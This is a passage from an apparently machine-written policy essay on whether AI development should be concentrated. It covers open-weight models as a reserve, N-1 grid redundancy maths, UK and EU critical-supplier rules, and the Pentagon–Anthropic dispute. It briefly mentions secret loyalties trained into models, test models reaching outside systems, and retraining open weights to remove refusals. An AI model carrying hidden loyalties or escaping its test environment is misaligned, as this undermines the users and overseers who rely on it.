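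Hadshar and Davidson's doubts about racing mostly concern China. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and merging them adds three months to the lead. The merged project could then pause for up to a year to work on safety without falling behind. But if China responds by merging its own developers and gains six months, the lead falls to six months, which allows a shorter pause than the nine months possible before the merger. Hadshar and Davidson expect that China would speed up, but say it might lack the computing power to gain much.

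They prefer several developers mainly because they fear abuse of power. One worry is secret loyalties, where a developer covertly trains a model to favour a small group's interests. Rival companies have the expertise to detect this and a reason to expose it. Competing companies also have to sell good models to survive, whereas a single project could keep its best systems for itself and the government. Laws could require it to share access and submit to oversight, but a project with that much power might ignore them.

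Rivals have already tested each other's models to a limited extent. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Such tests are most useful when the models have different faults, but some of their faults are similar. As Mascellino notes, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached outside systems, so having three developers didn't provide much diversity in this respect.

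A reader commenting on a forum version of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* objected that each new project is like another draw from an urn containing both safe and dangerous AIs. The reader argued that a dangerous AI could do more damage than a safe one could prevent, because destroying things is easier than protecting them. The reader concluded that society should draw as rarely as possible and inspect each AI carefully, even if developers aren't racing.

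A co-author replied that a single good developer might protect everyone. It could find a reliable way to make AI safe and share the method, or produce evidence of danger that convinces other developers to change course. The reader doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to their competitors.

The dispute is about whether one failure is enough to cause a disaster or one success is enough to prevent it. Suppose there are five projects, and two of them make their AI safe. If one failure is enough, the result is a disaster, and a single project with a 40% chance of success would have been better. If one success is enough, the disaster is prevented, while a single project would still have had a 60% chance of failing. The author thinks that one success is enough with current systems, but that one failure could be enough to cause a disaster once AI can design world-ending weapons.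 On that view, the right number of developers may fall as AI improves.

Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion also depends on how likely they think a disaster is. They put the risk from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% might reasonably accept more danger of abuse in return for fewer chances of disaster.

Most proposals for a single project try to limit that abuse in advance. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a project under direct US government control and would have the project continually assess whether it is on track to make its AI safe. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* prefers a coalition of democracies to a single government, under an arrangement that expires after a set time. Countries outside the coalition would get major benefits and assurances about their sovereignty. Forethought's *An international project to develop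 AGI* includes a draft treaty. These designs are more attractive than a project without limits, but they all face the problem of who would enforce the limits once the project had the most powerful AI.

Rising training costs can reduce the number of developers without reducing it to one. If training a frontier model costs $10 billion and customers would pay $25 billion in total, two developers could each take $12.5 billion and cover their training costs. Three would get about $8.3 billion each and lose money.

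### Open-weight models as a reserve

If the developer of an open-weight model goes bankrupt, raises prices or blocks a country, downloaded copies keep working. Such models are therefore the closest thing in AI to the grain reserves that the US government opened after the corn blight, and a hospital can store a copy at almost no cost.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones. For many tasks this gap matters little, because an organisation that was satisfied with the best model of early 2026 could probably manage with a similar one in an emergency. It matters more for difficult work, such as long programming tasks, where a weaker model may fail at a step that the rest depends on.

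The hardware is a bigger obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 H100s, or two standard eight-GPU servers. Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter reduces this to seven H100s, usually with some loss of quality. A large hospital could afford that, but a small clinic would have to rent the machines, perhaps from the same cloud company that its usual supplier relies on.

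A reserve for the whole economy would need far more. Open models handle 19% of US companies' tokens, according to Menlo, so they would have to handle more than five times as many if every closed model disappeared. Most of the chips that could do this work are in the data centres that run the closed models. If a developer failed for financial or legal reasons, the owners of those chips could load an open model onto them, but the weights would be little use if a fire or a power failure stopped the data centres.

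Open weights also make misuse easier. Anyone with a copy can retrain the model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse, and can do so on private machines where nobody is watching. The developer can't withdraw the copies if the model later proves dangerous. If Anthropic had released the weights of Mythos in April, it could not have added the safeguards it used in June.

A smaller gap in ability between open and closed models therefore makes open models a better reserve but gives defenders less time to prepare. If open models are six months behind, a company that falls back on one loses six months of progress, and a criminal who wants an ability that closed models refuse to provide may have to wait only six months for it. Developers could test open models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, or leave out dangerous abilities that a backup doesn't need, such as hacking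 in a model used by a hospital.

### Building AI and running on it

How many companies should be allowed to build the most capable systems is a separate question from how many suppliers society should be able to run on, though arguments about concentration often merge the two. One can favour few builders and many suppliers. Hadshar and Davidson mention a design of this kind, in which a central project trains models and tests their safety but must share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access.

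| Arrangement | Builders of the most capable models | Suppliers of AI services | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project sells its own service | 1 | 1 | any failure can reach everyone |
| One project shares its models with ten companies | 1 | 10 | all ten may repeat the same mistakes |
| Three developers each sell their own model | 3 | 3 | a thief has three targets |
| Three developers, with tested open models as a reserve | 3 | anyone with enough chips | people can misuse the open models |

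Ten companies that share a model can protect customers from outages, provided they use separate data centres with spare capacity. They offer much less protection from wrong answers or secret loyalties, because adapting the shared model may not remove faults from its original training. If three developers each train their own model, customers can at least compare them, though those models also share many errors.

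The accord deals mainly with how companies build and monitor models. None of its four layers covers spare capacity or what customers do when a service stops, although binding rules already cover these matters for power grids and some suppliers to banks. A developer's ability to withdraw a dangerous model depends on such arrangements. Anthropic could hold back Mythos fairly easily because nobody relied on it yet. If an auditor found a serious flaw in a model that hospitals and banks were already using, and its developer had more than half of the market, competitors probably could not take on most of the developer's customers. The developer would then be under great pressure to leave the model running.

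## Rules that set a level of redundancy: power grids and bank suppliers

A grid operator can switch off a faulty power line without cutting off customers, because the other lines have room for the electricity it was carrying. Most large grids follow the N-1 rule, which requires the system to keep working after the loss of any single major part. (N is the total number of parts.) Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union have begun to oversee the technology companies that banks depend on, but they largely let those companies decide how much spare capacity to keep.

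### What counts as a single loss

A single loss is usually one power line, transformer or generator, but grid rules also allow for parts that tend to fail together. British operators generally treat two lines on the same row of towers as one loss, because one accident can disconnect both. Under European rules, operators must always be ready to lose any one part. They decide case by case whether to prepare for losing several parts to one cause, such as a storm. They don't have to prepare for several unrelated failures at the same moment.

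Under rules like these, a data centre that ran models from two AI developers would count as one part. A rule that counted only developers would treat a fire there as two separate failures, so nobody would have to prepare for it.

To test a grid, the operator's software uses live measurements to estimate the flow through every line. It then removes one part at a time from a model of the grid and calculates where the electricity would go. Large operators check thousands of possible failures every few minutes. If a failure would overload another line, staff act before it happens, for example by paying one power station to produce less and another to produce more.

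Suppose three identical lines supply a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts. Together they could carry 300, but the operator limits them to 200 so that any two can carry the load if the third fails. Now suppose one of the lines can carry only 50 megawatts, though electricity still divides equally among them. If a larger line fails, the remaining two have a combined capacity of 150 megawatts but can carry only 100, because anything more would overload the small line. AI requests are easier to direct than electricity, but spare capacity for handling them can also be unusable. In November 2026, Microsoft's email gateway had enough servers, but a bug stopped them from carrying the load.

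After losing one component, the grid may not be able to survive losing another. Operators in North America generally have about 30 minutes to restore that ability. The N-1 rule therefore protects against a series of failures only if they are far enough apart for operators to recover between them.

### When one cause defeats the rule

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line north of London. A large offshore wind farm and a gas power station both lost output almost at once. Many small generators also disconnected because their safety settings reacted to the disturbance. Britain lost nearly 1,900 megawatts in total, but the grid operator had reserves to cover a loss of only about 1,000. Automatic equipment cut off around 1.1 million customers to keep the rest of the grid running, and their power returned within about 45 minutes. The small generators had many owners, but they provided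 little protection because they shared a safety setting.

A common cause can also raise demand while it reduces supply. In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas froze power stations and the equipment that supplied them with gas, just as people turned up their heating. At the worst point, about half of the state's generating capacity was unavailable, so a reserve large enough to replace the biggest power station would have made little difference. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days, and over 200 people died.

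N-1 cover therefore reduces the downtime that the beta-factor model treats as independent. It does little about downtime from shared causes unless the rule counts everything that fails together as one loss.

### How much capacity N-1 would take

The earlier pooling example had 100 users, each with a mean demand of 1 unit and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose k equal providers serve them, and when one fails, the others divide all the users equally. Each provider needs enough capacity for 100 ÷ (k − 1) users, again at the mean plus three standard deviations:

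Total capacity = k × [100/(k − 1) + 30/√(k − 1)]

For example, if one of five providers failed, the other four would have 25 users each. Each provider therefore needs 25 + (3 × 5) = 40 units, so the five together need 200.

| Providers | Capacity without cover | Capacity with N-1 cover | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 142 | 260 | 83% |
| 3 | 152 | 214 | 41% |
| 4 | 160 | 203 | 27% |
| 5 | 167 | 200 | 20% |
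| 10 | 195 | 211 | 8% |

With two providers, each must be able to serve everyone if the other fails, so half of the capacity is spare even at peak demand. With more providers, the others have less to cover when one fails, but each serves fewer users, whose peaks and troughs cancel out less well. Among systems with more than one provider, five providers need the least capacity, though four or six need almost as little. A single provider needs only 130 units, but no other provider can take over if it fails.

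These totals assume that users' demands are independent, that providers fail independently, and that adding a provider has no fixed cost. They also assume that each user's work stays with one provider until that provider fails. Here is how the cheapest number changes when each assumption is dropped in turn:

| Change | Cheapest number of providers | Total, in units of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 200 |
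| Users' demands have a correlation of 0.1 | 9 | 252 |
| Any two providers can fail together | 9 | 231 |
| Each provider has a fixed cost of 5 units | 4 | 223 |
| Each provider has a fixed cost of 20 units | 3 | 274 |
| Each provider has a fixed cost of 50 units | 2 | 360 |
| Work can go to any provider with room | as many as possible | 144 with ten |

Correlated demand makes large pools less useful, so it favours having more providers. With perfect correlation, two providers would need 800 units of capacity in total and ten would need 444. If one cause can stop two providers at once, the others need room for both groups of users, and the total spare capacity required is smaller when more providers share the load. Spare capacity doesn't help if one cause can stop every provider.

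Unrelated failures also sometimes coincide. If each of five providers is down 1% of the time, at least two are down together for nearly nine hours a year. With two down, the other three would have 120 units of capacity, which covers an average day's demand of 100 but leaves little margin.

Fixed costs matter most for companies that train their own models. A cloud company that adds another data centre can buy the same chips as everyone else, so four or five independent operators may be affordable. Each additional model developer has to pay for its own training, so the cheapest number of developers could easily be two or three.

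Backup capacity costs more when providers differ in size. To cover Anthropic's share of company spending, its competitors would need spare capacity for about 55 units of average demand, compared with 20 if there were five equal providers. A regulator could charge each provider for the reserve that its size makes necessary. A large provider would then have to weigh the savings from growing against the cost of covering its own failure.

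### Critical suppliers to British finance

Grid operators can run these tests because they can see the whole network, whereas banks can see only their own contracts. A 2023 British law therefore lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and two other regulators then oversee only the supplier's services that matter to finance.

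The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. They cover the relevant British or European companies of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). Form3, a payments company, says it runs its services on several clouds at once.

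The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024), issued with the other two regulators, sets out the duties. A designated company must decide the longest tolerable disruption to each important service and tell its customers. At least once a year, it must test whether it could stay within those limits in "severe but plausible" conditions, such as the loss of a key supplier, a power cut or a failed update. It must also rehearse its incident response with some of its customers at least every two years.

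The main weakness is that the company chooses its own limit. By Microsoft's account, the November email outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, which would have been within a 24-hour limit. The regulators have some influence, because the limit must be appropriate to the risk for the whole financial system and they can give a company binding directions. They also expect the company to consider whether a backup site could handle a sudden rise in demand. This is the closest the guidance comes to N-1, but it doesn't specify how much capacity the site must have.

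The regime has no track record yet. The first four companies have until July 2027 to carry out their first required tests. The regulators also haven't decided how to recover the cost of oversight. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that they are taking comments until 19 January 2027.

### The European Union's version

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied since January 2025. It puts more of the detailed duties on banks, insurers and other financial firms than on their technology suppliers, but EU supervisors oversee the most critical suppliers directly.

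Firms have to keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that supervisors used these registers to identify the most important suppliers, considering how easily firms could replace them. The first list, in November 2025, had 19 suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that they include cloud, data-centre and network companies and financial technology specialists. FStech's *EU names 19 ‘critical’ tech providers under DORA* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg among them.

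| | UK duties on designated suppliers | EU duties on financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable disruption | set a limit for each important service, including a time limit | analyse how much disruption the firm can tolerate |
| Testing | test severe scenarios at least yearly | test critical systems at least yearly, with simulated attacks every three years at selected firms |
| Exit | plan for an orderly end to the service and return customers' data | have an exit strategy for services behind critical functions |
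| Incidents | report serious incidents in stages | report major incidents, normally within 24 hours |
| Minimum number of suppliers | none | none |

British financial firms also have their own duties to manage disruption, which designation of a supplier doesn't replace.

DORA comes closest to a rule on diversity in Article 29. Before a firm signs a contract for a critical function, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends on that supplier for other critical functions, but it can still sign (Springlex reproduces the text in *Article 29 Preliminary assessment of ICT concentration risk at entity level*, 2022). The firm's strategy must take account of using several vendors, but only "where applicable", in the wording that the law firm Hannes Snellman publishes. The act's preamble rejects rigid caps on concentration because they could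 hinder business and restrict firms' contractual freedom.

The British guidance similarly says that concentration can make firms more resilient, but that it becomes more dangerous when customers can't easily replace a service or are important to the financial system. This is a reasonable argument against a fixed minimum number of suppliers, because three suppliers in one building could satisfy it, but a weaker argument against requiring enough spare capacity to survive the loss of that building.

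### Where AI developers stand

Neither the British list nor the first EU list includes a company that mainly sells AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft are on both, but as suppliers of cloud and other technology services. A bank that uses a model is still responsible for coping without it. *The AI Resilience Gap* points out that DORA treats an AI system that supports a financial service like any other technology, and that Britain's rules for banks also apply to AI.

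The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that concentration among suppliers of models and infrastructure could threaten the whole financial system. The 2024 guidance gives the example of many firms relying on one AI model, which could lead them all to make the same trades if it began to work badly. When the first designations were announced, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said that critical suppliers could introduce "new forms of systemic risk", according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

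Designation would help most with dependencies that customers can't see. A designated developer would have to map the suppliers behind its important services and manage the risks those suppliers create. If Anthropic were designated and served British banks from a rented computing site in Memphis, regulators could ask how much of that work would stop if the site lost power. They could ask a second developer the same question and learn that both used the site.

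The rules are less suited to wrong answers. The British definition of disruption includes a service "not performing as intended", so it could cover a model that gives bad advice, but a supplier has to set only a time limit. *The AI Resilience Gap* gives the example of a credit model that scores every application on time while its judgements get steadily worse for a new group of customers. It proposes that firms also set a limit on errors and check for them using cases with known answers.

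Suppose a bank's model handles 10,000 applications a day, and its error rate rises from 2% to 5%. After a month, it has made about 9,000 extra mistakes without any downtime. A daily test on 400 cases with known answers would find about 20 errors instead of the usual eight or so, too large an increase to be chance. The test works only if those cases resemble the new applications, so someone has to keep them up to date.

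The paper also argues that a fallback is worthless if it exists only in a document. A bank with an AI assistant can fall back on its call centre as long as it keeps enough trained staff. If it cuts the call centre to save money, as Klarna did for a time by reducing hiring, the written plan stays the same but no longer works. Similarly, a bank that replaces its rules for spotting suspicious payments with a model loses its fallback if it discards the rules. Both bank examples are invented, and the paper has no figures on how many firms have fallbacks like these. A regulator could find out by requiring firms to run a service without AI for a day.

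### Replacing a provider by order

Exit plans assume that a customer can move to another provider, and in 2026 the US government tried to switch at short notice. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which threatened its sales to defence contractors.

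Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, so a replacement was available, at least in principle. But Claude was already in use on those networks, and The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used it in strikes on Iran soon after the order. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

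The dispute is a poor measure of how long replacement takes, because officials chose the six-month deadline and the courts intervened before it expired. The dispute does suggest that signing a second contract took less time than preparing the new model, which needed security approval, connections to military software and testing on the work that Claude had been doing. Computing capacity was probably less of a problem, because even a customer as large as the Pentagon accounts for only part of the demand for AI.

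N-1 cover for a customer like this would mean keeping a second developer's model approved, connected and in regular use. The British guidance lists legal and political problems among the reasons a service might end, so a supplier's exit plan should cover a dispute of this kind. But the supplier doesn't have to hand over its technology beyond what an orderly exit requires. A bank would get its data back but still have to adapt its prompts and checks to a different model.

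### Changing the market instead

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wants to make customers less dependent on the largest suppliers. After CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, EFF (2024) argued that weak antitrust enforcement had let a few companies trap their customers. In its account, a vendor sells a cheap bundle of services, makes competitors' products difficult to use with them, and later raises the price. An organisation that wants to change its email provider may have to move its data by hand or hire consultants. EFF proposed antitrust enforcement and interoperability as remedies, as Mir did in 2026.

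CrowdStrike doesn't fit the antitrust argument well. EFF acknowledges that the company wasn't a monopoly and that the three largest firms in its market controlled only half of it. The faulty update spread because CrowdStrike sent it to all its customers at once, which a smaller company could also do. Breaking up a large cloud company also wouldn't immediately make failures independent, because its successors would start with the same software.

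The main objection is cost. The computer scientist Timothy Wood, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How do cloud service outages happen?*, says that large providers can offer cheaper services because of their size, and better ones too. EFF itself accepts that renting from a large company may be cost-effective. Carnegie Endowment (2022) says it is unclear what structure would be best for the cloud market, and warns that a provider everyone depends on may take business risks whose costs would fall on governments and major customers.

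The capacity calculation limits the cost objection. If customers don't need cover for the loss of a provider, concentration saves money, because one provider needs 130 units of capacity and five need 167 in total. If they do need that cover, two providers need 260 units in total and five need 200, so five are cheaper than two unless fixed costs are high. The cost objection is therefore stronger for companies that train leading models than for those that rent out computing.

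Interoperability is cheaper than breaking up companies. Many AI services already accept requests in similar formats, and software can translate between them. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to remove obstacles to switching and is due to ban switching charges from 12 January 2027. But a common format won't make a new model respond to an old prompt the way the previous model did. If most customers use the same program to switch between models, that program can become a shared point of failure.

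Being able to switch providers easily also doesn't create spare capacity. In the example without cover, two providers have 71 units each, so if one fails, the other can't meet even the average demand of 100.
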